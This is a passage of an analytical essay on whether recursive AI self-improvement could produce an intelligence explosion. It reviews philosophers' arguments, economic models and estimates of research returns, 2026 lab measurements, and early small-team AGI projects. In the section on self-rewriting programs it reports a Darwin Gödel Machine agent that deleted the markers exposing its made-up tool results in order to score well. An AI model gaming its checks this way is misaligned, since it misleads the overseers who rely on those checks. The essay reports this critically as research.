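Chalmers also showed that the argument does not need a general measure of intelligence. It needs only an ability that, as it increases, makes a system better at creating systems with still more of it. Programming might be one such ability. But an explosion in programming ability would bring an explosion in scientific or diplomatic ability only if those abilities rise with it. Chalmers expected enough of them to do so. He thought the most likely obstacle to an explosion was people or machines choosing not to build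 the next system.

### Returns on reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), Yudkowsky treated the same step as a question about investment. He described three possible outcomes, which depend on k, the size of each gain compared with the one before:

- In a "fizzle", k is below 1. Returns might grow only with the logarithm of the work, for example. A million units of work would then buy 6 units of improvement, and reinvesting those would add about three millionths of a unit. Millions of copies of John von Neumann would achieve little more than one.
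- In a "combustion", k is slightly above 1, as it seems to be for the world economy. AI does a growing share of the world's research, and economic growth gradually speeds up. Yudkowsky attributed roughly this view to Hanson.
- In an "explosion", k is well above 1 and the gains come back quickly. The AI rewrites its software or acquires more computers, and has become able to design new technology by the time those gains run out.

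The speed of the return matters as much as its size. The reaction in the first nuclear reactor doubled every two minutes, and it would have died away without the 0.6 percent of neutrons that came late, from the decay of fission products. If the other neutrons alone had multiplied by the same factor in each generation, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. Having to wait for a new chip factory would slow an AI's self-improvement in the same way.

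Yudkowsky's evidence for high returns came from human evolution. Getting from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as getting from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, so brains apparently did not become exponentially harder to improve. He called this argument "incredibly oversimplified". It also concerns natural selection, and the improvements that are hard for evolution may not be the ones that are hard for an engineer. He proposed that everyone in the debate write down a curve relating investment to returns, so that historical evidence could rule out some of the curves.

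### Thorstad's objections

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2022) was willing to grant that machines might approach human intelligence, but he disputed the growth that the hypothesis's advocates expected afterwards. They need accelerating growth to last until machines are several orders of magnitude more intelligent than people, and he thought such an extraordinary claim required extraordinary evidence. Many things grow explosively for a while and then stop. For example, a well-known 1960 model extrapolated the growth of the world's population and predicted that it would become infinite by 2026, but it is now a little over 8 billion.

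Thorstad expected a slowdown mainly because good ideas get harder to find. He compared research to fishing in a pond, where the easiest fish are caught first. In the 1950s, a billion dollars of research, adjusted for inflation, led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States. By the 2000s, the same amount led to fewer than one. Between 1971 and 2014, the chip industry kept Moore's law going only by increasing its research effort eighteenfold. Thorstad argued that the difficulty comes from the problems themselves, not from who works on them, so AI researchers would face it too.

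He is right about that, but his chip example doesn't show that a feedback loop would stall. Over those 43 years, at one doubling every two years, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled about four times, so each doubling of effort yielded about five doublings in transistors. If the research workforce had grown as fast as the chips improved, effort would have risen far more than was needed to sustain that pace.

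Thorstad separately objected to that step because better computers don't bring a proportionate gain in intelligence. Transistor counts rose about 33-million-fold in fifty years, but nobody would call today's computers 33 million times as intelligent. In chess, Go and weather prediction, exponential growth in computing power has brought roughly linear gains in performance.

The answer depends partly on the choice of scale. The philosopher Toby Ord pointed out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that chess ratings are logarithms of a player's strength, so steady gains in rating are exponential gains in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Neither scale is the correct one. The loop depends on how much a more capable AI speeds up AI research, which a chess rating can't measure.

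Thorstad also argued, in line with Amdahl's law, that a single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process. This is a good objection to unlimited growth, but a process limited to a tenfold speed-up would still make a decade of progress in a year.

He was more successful against the positive arguments. Chalmers's example of Turing comes from the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available, so it is weak evidence about the fortieth generation of self-improving machines. Chalmers also confuses intelligence with skill at design, since many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but designed no computers.

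Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) includes a model in which a machine's intelligence doubles in 7.5 months and becomes infinite after 18. In the model, improvement gets easier as the machine becomes more able. Bostrom supported this assumption by supposing that computer capacity had doubled every 18 months under roughly constant effort, but the eighteenfold increase in effort contradicts that.

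*What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a reply to the philosophical critics, accepts that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable. It argues that self-improvement could still quickly change what AI systems can do, by enough to matter for safety. Thorstad's case does not rule this out, because he set out to refute growth of many orders of magnitude.

### A model of the loop

Both sides can be right about their main point, since ideas may get harder to find while the number of AI researchers rises. A standard economic model shows which effect is stronger. Let S be the level of AI software, measured by how much research it can do on a fixed set of computers. Let C be the total research on that software so far. Both start at 1.

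1. Suppose that S = C^r, so each doubling of cumulative research multiplies S by 2^r.
2. To double S, researchers must multiply C by 2^(1/r). Each doubling of S therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much research as the one before. This is how the model represents ideas getting harder to find.
3. AI systems do all the research. When S doubles, the same computers do twice as much of it in a day.
4. So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2, or 2^((1−r)/r), times as long as the one before.

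The table shows what follows if the first doubling takes a year:

| r | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time to reach infinity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 1,023 years | Never |
| 0.83 | 1.15 times | 21 years | Never |
| 1 | The same | 10 years | Never |
| 1.07 | 0.96 times | 8.2 years | 23 years |
| 1.2 | 0.89 times | 6.3 years | 9.2 years |
| 2 | 0.71 times | 3.3 years | 3.4 years |

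When r is above 1, progress keeps accelerating even without more people or chips, but the acceleration can be gradual. If the first doubling takes a year and r is 1.07, the software takes about eight years to improve a thousandfold (ten doublings), compared with ten years at r = 1. Raising r further can't reduce this below about two years, because in this model each doubling takes more than half as long as the last. A takeoff within months therefore requires a much shorter first doubling. If the first doubling took a month and r were 2, ten doublings would take a little over three months.

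Ord argued that such models reach infinity because they treat improvement as continuous. A real loop has a "generation time", the time it takes to produce an improved system and put it to work. If that time never falls below some minimum, only finitely many generations fit into any finite period, so growth can't become infinite in that time, however much each generation adds.

At r = 2, the ninth doubling in the table would take 23 days. If training and testing a new system took at least a month, and each system were at most twice as good as the last, growth would level off at one doubling a month. That would still be a 4,096-fold improvement every year. Ord therefore expects a period of acceleration, followed by steady growth at machine speed and then a plateau. A minimum generation time, like the fabrication delays in the argument from faster computers, rules out a mathematical singularity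 but not very rapid change.

### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) looked mainly at how much less computing power a model needs each year to reach a fixed score on a set of graduate-level science questions. By that measure, efficiency rises 3.2-fold a year. Combining this estimate with three others based on training lowered the figure to 2.5-fold. Staff numbers at leading laboratories grew about 2.4-fold a year. Dividing the logarithm of efficiency growth by that of staff growth gives an r of 0.92 / 0.86, or 1.07. Using the science questions alone gives 1.36.

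Tadepalli compared this result with earlier estimates by Eth and Davidson, Davidson and Houlden, Erdil and colleagues, and Ho and Whitfill:

| Estimate | Field | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil and colleagues | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
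| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | Several areas of software | None given | 1 to 4 |

Most of the central values are above 1, but most of the ranges extend below it. All of these estimates describe research done mostly by people, so they apply to AI systems doing research only if extra AI work adds to progress in the same way as extra human work.

Tadepalli doubts that the standard model always holds, because it implies that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore separates efficiency (how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power) from capability (the share of research tasks it can do at all). If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need people limit progress, and if only capability improves, AI has to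 spread the same computing power over more tasks. Self-sustaining acceleration requires both to improve fast enough.

Tadepalli estimated capability using results from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. METR measures how long a task can be, in human working time, for a model to have a 50 percent chance of completing it. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023. Tadepalli estimated from the spread of task lengths in METR's tests that each doubling automates about 60 percent of the work that people still have to do.

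On these figures, capability easily meets its condition, with a return of 3.45 where 1 is enough, and efficiency barely meets its own. When Tadepalli varied all the inputs within plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49 percent of 200,000 simulations. Tadepalli warned against reading this as the probability of an explosion. The 49 percent figure mostly shows how poor the data are, and the rate of efficiency progress accounts for more of the uncertainty than all the other inputs combined.

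The model also qualifies Thorstad's point about bottlenecks. If AI does 90 percent of the tasks and every task is needed in a fixed proportion, research can go at most ten times as fast, because moving all the people to the remaining tenth gives those tasks ten times as many workers. If progress on some tasks can partly make up for slow progress on others, the limit is higher, and at the degree of substitution Tadepalli used, it is about 370 times.

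### Whether computing power runs short

AI researchers also need computers for their experiments. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) describes a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the research workforce, which then builds better AI systems. It warns that limited computing power for experiments or limited training data may slow the loop. Tadepalli's estimate leaves out these limits because it counts only the computing power that runs the AI researchers.

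*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that OpenAI used about 10 percent of its research computing in 2024 for the final training of its models. The other 90 percent went to experiments and other training runs whose results never became part of a product.

Suppose the standard model is changed slightly so that research needs both workers and experiments, and doubling the workers alone multiplies the pace of research by 2^s, where s is between 0 and 1. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(1/r − s) times as long as the last, so the loop sustains itself only if r is greater than 1/s. If workers and experiments matter equally, s is 0.5 and r has to be above 2. The highest central estimate in the table is 1.89, at which each doubling would take about 2 percent longer than the one before.

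Counting the past growth of both staff and chips doesn't avoid the problem. Each has grown roughly threefold a year, so including both hardly changes the estimate of r. It does change the forecast, because in a software explosion the workforce grows while the stock of chips stays the same.

The outlook is worse if researchers can't make up for missing experiments. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is 0 if it can't. Suppose researchers and experiments start out equally important and the number of experiments stays fixed. At an elasticity of 0.5, even an unlimited number of AI researchers could only double the pace of research. At 0.8 they could multiply it by up to 16, and at 1 or above there is no limit. Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate the elasticity from AI companies' spending. Cunningham and colleagues call those findings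 inconclusive.

There is also evidence that many new methods help mainly in very large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithms had improved faster at large scale than at small scale. If so, some of the progress that researchers credit to better ideas depended on having more chips, and better ideas alone would bring less improvement.

AI researchers could make do with less computing power by planning their experiments more carefully or learning more from small ones. More capable AI also brings in more money, which buys more chips. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes three feedback loops, in which AI improves software, chip design and chip production. If the software loop is too weak to sustain a takeoff by itself, software and chip design together might still be enough. The production loop has the longest delays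 because it involves building factories. A shortage of computing power might therefore stretch a takeoff from months to years without preventing it.

### Programs that rewrite themselves

The models describe a whole research field, but the writers of the early 2000s imagined a single program improving its own code. In 2003 the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published the most exact design for one, the Gödel machine. It starts with a complete formal description of its hardware, its code, its goal and what is known about its surroundings. One part of the program acts in the world while another searches for proofs. The machine can rewrite any part of itself, including the proof searcher, and does so as soon as it proves that making the change now is better than continuing to search.

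A Gödel machine rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is useful. This ensures that every rewrite is worth making, if the machine's description of itself and its environment is accurate. But the machine may not find many such rewrites, because it is extremely hard to prove that a change to a complicated program is useful, and some useful changes may be impossible to prove. In 2010 Chalmers noted that nobody had implemented a Gödel machine and that the practical obstacles were large.

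The Darwin Gödel Machine, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues built in 2025, replaces the proofs with tests. It starts with one coding agent, a program that uses a language model to write and edit software. The system then repeats a cycle:

1. It picks an agent from an archive.
2. That agent edits a copy of its own code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming problems.
4. If the new agent still works, it joins the archive, even if it scores worse than its parent.

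Over 80 rounds, the best agent's score on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 percent. On a second benchmark, Polyglot, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 percent. The system did better than versions in which the agent making the changes stayed the same, so some of the gains helped produce later ones.

But the agents improved only the tools and instructions around the language model, not the model itself, and people had designed the improvement cycle. One agent was given the task of no longer making up its tools' results, and it deleted the markers that revealed when it did so. Like the Eurisko heuristic that got credit for other heuristics' discoveries, it had found a way to score well without doing the work. Ord expects any loop that redesigns only the tools around a fixed model to run out of improvements quickly.

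Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, also from 2025, was applied more directly to the development of AI. It uses Gemini, the company's language model, to propose changes to programs, scores the results automatically and builds on the best. It found a way to multiply two 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers in 48 multiplications, one fewer than the previous best method, which dated from 1969. It also made an operation used in Gemini's training 23 percent faster, which shortened the whole training run by about 1 percent.

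This was a form of self-improvement, since Gemini had helped to train its successor, but the gain was small. For such gains to grow from one generation to the next, training 1 percent faster would have to help the next Gemini find a further saving of more than 1 percent.

Later in 2025 Wang, Piękos and colleagues reported, in their paper on a system called the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that an agent's own score was a poor guide to how good its descendants would become, so they chose agents by how well their descendants did. This is direct evidence for Thorstad's distinction between being capable and being good at designing capable systems. The proportionality thesis requires the two to rise together, and in these programs they often didn't.

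### What laboratories measured in 2026

By 2026 AI companies could measure the loop in their own research. In June, Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that its staff were adding about eight times as much code per person each day as in 2021 to 2024. More code doesn't mean proportionately more research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that the increase implied researchers were more than twice as productive, if the new code was as good and concise as the old. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* noted that human code review had become the company's bottleneck, as Amdahl's law would suggest.

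Anthropic also tested Claude's judgement, which matters more to research than typing speed. It compared Claude's choice of what to do next with the human researcher's at difficult moments in real research sessions. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, Claude did as well as the human 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent by April 2026. The human may have been likely to go wrong at these moments, so the results don't show that Claude would choose better throughout a project.

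Three companies gave broader figures in the autumn:

- Anthropic estimated in September that Claude had led 26 percent of its AI research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 percent in February. The estimate relied on ratings by Anthropic's own models.
- OpenAI reported in November, in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier*, that its agents had completed 46 percent of research tasks of two to four hours without help in October, compared with 23 percent in March. They succeeded at 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing the code that serves models to users.
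- Google DeepMind reported in October that AI wrote most of its production code but had not significantly sped up its progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*, about 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, and the company's internal index of capability had risen at a steady rate.

The Anthropic and OpenAI figures show AI doing more of the work. Google DeepMind's figures show that this needn't make the whole field move faster, at least while people remain involved in most of it. Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of Google DeepMind's leaders, seemed to take a different view in an interview published on 29 November, calling recursive self-improvement a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains. His remark may be compatible with the figures. As Cunningham and colleagues point out, some people use the term for any technology that contributes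 to its own improvement, and AI can do that without its progress speeding up.

The clearest sign of faster progress came from OpenAI's records of pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen. In November METR calculated, in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, that the loss had fallen about seven times as fast since early 2026 as from 2022 to 2025. Standard scaling laws would have suggested a slowdown. Sceptics who expect steady growth have to explain this large change in a basic measure of AI progress.

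### Telling faster progress from self-sustaining progress

For its first few months, a burst of progress can look much like the start of an explosion even if the loop doesn't sustain itself. Suppose AI makes every researcher seven times as productive, once, and nothing else changes. If r is 1, each doubling of software needs twice as much research as the last. If the next doubling would have taken a year without AI, it now takes one-seventh of a year, the one after takes two-sevenths, and the third takes four-sevenths. The laboratory gets three doublings in the first year, but the fourth takes more than a year.

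Cunningham and colleagues therefore define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that continues without any growth in staff, computing power or other outside inputs. They measure AI capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and calculate that the acceleration would sustain itself if each extra point made research at least 15 percent more productive.

They compared two of Anthropic's models, 16 points apart, to see how close companies were to the threshold. The older one, from February 2025, had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. For the newer one, they used a survey that Anthropic had published with a different model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's staff said in the survey that Claude made them about four times as productive, which works out to 9 percent per point. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain. The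 true return may have been well below 9 percent, because the staff's figure was probably too high and people are only one input to research. But the return was rising, and their paper came out before OpenAI and METR reported on the falling loss.

They also warn that a real acceleration could still end early. AI might improve only the parts of the work that are easy to check, such as making existing code run faster. If code already uses half of a chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast. The parts that AI can't improve would then limit how fast the work goes.

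The most informative test would keep staff and computing power fixed, give researchers a better model, and time the next few doublings in efficiency. If each took less time than the last, r would be above 1 in those conditions. Companies could run a partial version of this test by giving randomly chosen teams a newer model and comparing the teams' results. Cunningham and colleagues also want companies to publish how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents. They found no public figures on research spending for AI agents. Anthropic has gone further than most, since Favaro and Wright sorted its model research into 378 kinds of task and rated how far AI had automated each. But they published only totals, so Tadepalli couldn't use the ratings to measure capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do.

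Ord showed that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an explosion without an assumption about what happens afterwards, because returns can rise or fall later. He suggested that companies also report how long they take to train and deploy each new generation of models, since that limits how fast the loop can run.

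## Whether a small team could start it and pull ahead

Even if AI can drive its own improvement, a few volunteers matter only if they can start the process before richer groups do and then keep the gains. Several people from the mailing lists believed this was possible. The Singularity Institute, Goertzel and the entrepreneur Peter Voss all set out to build a general intelligence with small teams, and none succeeded.

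### Flare and the institute's seed AI

The Singularity Institute began accepting donations on 8 April 2001, according to Timelines. Its first software project was Flare, the programming language from Yudkowsky's 2000 plan. KurzweilAI's *XML-based ‘Flare’ programming language project launched* (2001) announced it that July, with the programmer Dmitriy Myshkin in charge. PLDB's *Flare* lists five creators, including Myshkin and Yudkowsky.

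In the older language Lisp, programs and data are both lists, so one program can easily read and change another. Flare would use annotated XML for the same purpose. The Singularity Institute (2001) hoped that Flare would let an AI "introspect and tinker with its own source code". The developers expected to start coding in late August. They already doubted that Flare would be ready when work on the AI began, and planned to write the prototype in Python if it wasn't.

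Flare later lapsed as the institute turned to the problem of Friendly AI, according to Wikipedia's *Singularity Institute* (2011). The seed AI never got past the design stage. Both projects had little money. *SIAI Fundraising*, an analysis of the institute's tax filings, found that the institute's grants from 2002 to 2004 went to Yudkowsky for his own work. A three-month appeal in 2004 raised $35,000. A larger drive that ended in February 2006 raised $200,000, with PayPal co-founder Peter Thiel matching donations up to $100,000. Part of that money was for a conference at Stanford, which 1,300 people attended.

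By then Yudkowsky had decided that he didn't know how to build a seed AI safely. The institute never seriously tried to build one, so its record is weak evidence about whether a small team could.

### Webmind and Novamente

Goertzel did try, with far more people. He and five co-founders started Webmind to create "the world's first truly intelligent computer program" and sell it. At its largest, the company had 130 staff, 60 of them in Brazil. A week after it closed, Goertzel (2001), in *Waking Up from the Economy of Dreams*, described how it had been funded. One co-founder's family paid for the first few months of 1998. An article in the *Wall Street Journal* then attracted wealthy readers, and a venture capital firm followed. One of the firm's partners told potential investors that Webmind was "the best cocktail party investment you'll ever see", since they would have a good story even if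 the company turned out to be a swindle.

Goertzel's design treated a mind as a huge population of small programs, or agents, which find patterns in one another and create new agents. Separate modules handled reasoning, language, learning by simulated evolution, and feelings and goals. After one complete rewrite of the core, the engineers had all the modules running together for the first time at the start of 2001. Two problems remained:

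- The system had hundreds of numerical settings, such as how speculative its reasoning should be. They affected one another in complicated ways, so it was very hard to find values that worked together.
- It ran hundreds of times too slowly for anyone to begin teaching it. This made the first problem worse, because each experiment with the settings took so long.

The system had more than 750,000 lines of Java, and one engineer rewrote its most important parts in about 5,000 lines of C. Goertzel expected changes like this to make the system several orders of magnitude faster. But a foreign media company pulled out of a multimillion-dollar investment at the last moment, and Webmind closed on 2 April 2001. In the notice of its likely bankruptcy, Webmind said the human-level version was due in mid-2002.

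Goertzel blamed bad luck, poor marketing and the lack of a product that sold easily. He wished he had asked for five years of funding in 1998. He believed the thinking machine was three-quarters finished, but in 1999, and again at the end of 2000, his team had thought they were very close to real intelligence.

Goertzel began again with a new system called Novamente, written in C++. Six years later, in *Brain Modeling versus Computer Science Approaches to AGI*, Goertzel (2007) estimated that his team had implemented about 40 percent of the design. The team had worked on it in their spare time until that year, when three people began working on it full-time. American government agencies had paid to use parts of it for analysing language and finding patterns in data, but no customer would fund the whole system. The team was teaching the program through a humanoid figure in a simulated world,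 where it learned to play fetch and to remember that a hidden object still exists. Goertzel thought Novamente could reach general intelligence in five years if it got enough funding and everything went right.

Goertzel's best-known forecast came in a 2006 talk, "Ten years to the Singularity if we really try". Wood (2008) recalled in *Anticipating the singularity* that the following year's version was "Nine years to the Singularity if we really really try". At a conference in October 2009, Goertzel said that seven years were left and the project needed money and C++ programmers (The New Atlantis, 2009). All three talks pointed to 2016. Forecasters rarely keep to the same date as it gets closer, but the condition about really trying made the forecast almost impossible to refute. His group released part of Novamente's code in 2008 as the basis of OpenCog, which didn't reach general intelligence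 either.

Lack of money can't be the whole explanation. If computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months, it grows about 250-fold in 12 years. By the mid-2010s, cheaper hardware would have made up for much of Webmind's slowness even if nobody had improved the code. OpenCog ran on faster machines and still fell far short. It was a different program, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that these designs lacked something besides speed.

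### Adaptive AI

Voss had previously built a business software company and taken it public. In *Adaptive Intelligence Inc*, Voss (2001) invited fellow futurists in December 2001 to join or invest in a new company that would build a general intelligence engine. He wrote that programmers didn't need AI experience because the project covered "totally new territory". A year later, in *Seeking additional team members for AGI project*, Voss (2002) was looking for one or two more people, whom he would pay mainly in shares.

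Voss (2002) set out the design in *Essentials of general intelligence*. He thought intelligence came from a small number of basic abilities working closely together, and that existing hardware was good enough. His program would start at roughly the level of an animal and store everything it learned in a single network that reorganised itself. He called this approach seed AI and expected the system first to learn from experience, then to understand its own design well enough to improve it. The first tests were simple tasks in two-dimensional virtual worlds, such as getting through a maze. Other programs had done such tasks many times, but Voss wanted one program to do them all without task-specific code.

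He also explained why so few people were trying. He estimated, with admitted exaggeration, that 80 percent of AI researchers didn't believe in general intelligence, 80 percent of the rest thought a human-level machine was impossible or very far off, 80 percent of those remaining worked on narrower projects, and 80 percent of those still left had poor concepts, which leaves one researcher in 625.

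The company, by now called Adaptive AI, was moving from prototypes to full development in April 2005, when it advertised for a technical chief who would hire up to 20 or 30 engineers and scientists (Dienes, 2005, *Job*). It finished its first engine in 2008 and began to sell it. Selling it took over the company, and Voss said that the research on general intelligence was "essentially halted" (Futurism, *AGI Innovations secures $4 Million in Funding to develop AGI*). In 2014 he started a successor company to resume the research. It built another prototype, but around 2019 he turned to commercial work again and added hand-written rules for call centres.

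In late 2024 Voss removed those rules and went back to working on general intelligence. In *The Secret is Out*, he describes a team of 12, about half of whom write lessons and tests for the system. He puts its language and reasoning at the level of a child of three or four. The commercial version has brought in more than $100 million over the years. He believes that 50 more people could bring the system to adult level within 18 to 24 months.

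### What the failures refute

These projects are evidence about how hard it is to start recursive self-improvement and how well the founders could judge their own progress. None of them produced a program that could redesign itself, so they didn't test what would happen after that.

The failures of Webmind, Novamente and Adaptive AI don't show that small teams can't succeed. If each had a 10 percent chance, all three would fail 73 percent of the time, but if each had a 90 percent chance, all three would fail only once in a thousand times. The failures are therefore strong evidence against the founders' confidence but only weak evidence against the more modest belief that a small team might get lucky. Calculations like those behind the case for haste, in which even a tiny chance of success justifies the effort, still hold despite the failures, but the predicted dates do not.

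Webmind and Adaptive AI also both had to sell something during the years it would take to build a general intelligence. Customers wanted software that did one job well, and building it left the engineers less time for the general system. Yudkowsky's non-profit avoided this problem but raised much less money.

### How companies built capable AI

The most capable AI systems came from a method that these projects had mostly set aside. Engineers don't write out the parts of a mind and connect them. They train a neural network, in roughly these steps:

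1. They set up a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random.
2. The network reads some text and predicts what comes next.
3. A procedure called backpropagation calculates how changing each weight would have affected the error, and the training program adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce it.
4. The training program repeats this over trillions of words. Later training lets the network attempt tasks, such as fixing a program, and strengthens whatever led to success.

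Webmind's engineers struggled to set a few hundred numbers by hand. GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion. The training procedure set all of them, so no one had to understand in detail how the parts of a mind should fit together.

Voss knew about backpropagation and rejected it. In 2002 he thought researchers relied on it too much and neglected systems that learn continuously by themselves. His current system still doesn't use it. He says that large language models can't become general intelligences because they can't take in new knowledge as they go. He also notes that people learn to speak without reading trillions of words or using gigawatts of power. That is a good reason to think a method exists that needs far less data and power, and a small team could find it. But by his own account, his system has the abilities of a small child, while language models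 now carry out hours of professional work.

Training also changed what self-improvement involves. A seed AI would become more intelligent by reading and rewriting its own source code. But the code that runs a neural network is fairly short, and you can learn little from it about what the network can do. The network's abilities are in its weights, which nobody wrote and researchers can only partly interpret. A model that helps build a better model therefore has to work much as human researchers do, by changing the data or the training method, running an experiment and measuring the result. This takes a great deal of computing power, however well the model understands code.

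Yudkowsky was closer to the truth about programming. In the 2000 plan, he called source code "the ancestral savannah of computer-based intelligence", and programming did become one of the first professional skills that language models mastered. But they learned it mainly from code people had written, and nobody had to build them a special sense for it.

### Small insights and large budgets

Small groups made some of the most important discoveries in AI. In 2012 three researchers at the University of Toronto trained a network on two gaming graphics cards for less than a week, and it beat every rival at recognising objects in photographs. In 2017 eight researchers, most of them at Google, introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. They trained their largest version in three and a half days on eight chips.

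Neither group pulled ahead of the world. Both published their methods, and others copied them within months. Further progress came largely from making the networks bigger, which only rich organisations could afford. Even DeepMind, which began as a start-up in 2010, became part of Google four years later.

The early projects had assumed that ideas matter much more than hardware. Yudkowsky supported this with a calculation, quoted by Wood, about factoring a 75-digit number. A 2007 supercomputer running a 1977 method would need ten years, but a 1977 Apple II running a 2007 method would need three. Yudkowsky said he would also choose the modern theory and the Apple II for any AI problem that wasn't very easy.

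An Apple II with modern theory would have been a bad choice for the methods that worked. OpenAI needed about 3 × 10^23 arithmetic operations to train GPT-3. An Apple II could do fewer than 1,000 a second, so the training would have taken at least ten trillion years. The supercomputer with 1970s theory would have failed too, because the theory lacked an effective way to train large networks. Better ideas greatly reduce the computing power that AI needs, but a project needs both.

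Yudkowsky's 2000 plan asked for about $100,000 to start and suggested that $100 million to $1 billion or more might produce a seed AI in time. In 2026 Amazon planned capital spending of about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (October 2026). Together they planned to spend up to $740 billion, or about $2 billion a day. Much of the money pays for serving customers rather than research, and a single training run costs far less. But the same data centres can do both, so the companies that serve the most customers can also run the largest experiments.

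A small team can still raise enough money to try. The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (May 2026) reported on Recursive Superintelligence, an eight-founder company that plans to build AI that improves its own code. GV's *Recursive Superintelligence*, written by one of the company's main investors, put its early funding at $650 million. That is 6,500 times what Yudkowsky asked for to get started, but within the range he thought might pay for a seed AI. The founders are well-known researchers, and they can start from coding models that other companies spent billions to develop.

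Yudkowsky's original plan was also a better guide to this than the one that replaced it. He first wrote that "it'll take an industry", then later decided that a small private team might manage. AI did take an industry, but a few large companies dominate it, and they keep their best work secret instead of sharing it as he had proposed.

### How far ahead the leaders are

A large company could still pull ahead of everyone else, as Yudkowsky expected a single project to do when he debated the question with Hanson in 2008. OpenAI did have a long lead at first. It released GPT-4 in March 2023, and its rivals took about a year to match the model.

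The leaders are now much closer together. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November 2026, and it scored 174 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, five points above the previous record, or about four months of progress at the recent rate of 14 points a year. By 17 November, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it, as Epoch AI reported in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026).

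Other developers aren't far behind. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka compared the best public models with those whose weights anyone can download. He estimated that the best downloadable model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, about six. The gap may be wider in some fields. In October, Epoch AI estimated it at six to seven months for cybersecurity.

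These figures cover only the models that companies have released. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI both have far more powerful models that they haven't released. OpenAI has done this before, having finished training GPT-4 about seven months before the public saw it. The gap between the two companies could therefore be much larger than their public models suggest, or just as small. Because both reportedly have such models, the report is better evidence that they are ahead of everyone else than that one is ahead of the other.

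Secrecy could also widen the gaps. Ideas spread when researchers change jobs or publish papers, and when developers train models on the output of other developers' models. According to Axios, staff at the two companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. If they did, rivals could not learn from those models' output, though they could still hire the companies' staff.

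So far, events have fit Hanson's view better. Insights have spread quickly, the leading companies buy most of their chips from others, and no project has stayed far ahead for long. But the industry is more concentrated than in his model of competitive markets, because so few companies can pay for the largest training runs. Yudkowsky was right that a few general insights could improve a wide range of abilities at once, since one training method now produces models that can program, translate and do mathematics. But all this happened while people did most of the research, and Yudkowsky's prediction was about what happens when AI does it.

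### How large a lead would settle it

The same lead in time gives a larger advantage in capability when progress is faster. If two companies follow the same path three months apart and software doubles in efficiency once a year, the leader's software is only 1.2 times as efficient as the follower's. If efficiency doubles every month, the leader's software is eight times as efficient.

One test of a decisive lead is whether a company can do more research than all its rivals combined. Suppose the company has a fifth of the world's AI chips, and AI systems do all the research. Its rivals together have four times as much computing power, so its software has to be more than four times as efficient as theirs. That is a lead of two doublings. The first two rows of the table use Tadepalli's estimates that software efficiency rises 2.5-fold or 3.2-fold a year, and the other rows assume faster progress.

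| Time for software efficiency to double | Lead needed for a fourfold advantage | Advantage from a three-month lead |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 18 months | 1.3 times |
| 7 months | 14 months | 1.3 times |
| 3 months | 6 months | 2 times |
| 1 month | 2 months | 8 times |
| 1 week | 2 weeks | About 8,000 times |

At the rates in the first two rows, a company would need to be more than a year ahead, which none appears to be. This threshold is only a rough guide. Rivals wouldn't pool their work, so a smaller lead might be enough to beat each of them separately. But a company that does most of the world's AI research doesn't yet control the world's factories, armies or power stations, and it would need time to turn better software into industrial or military power. A rival could also erase the lead by stealing the model's weights, if it had enough chips to run the model.

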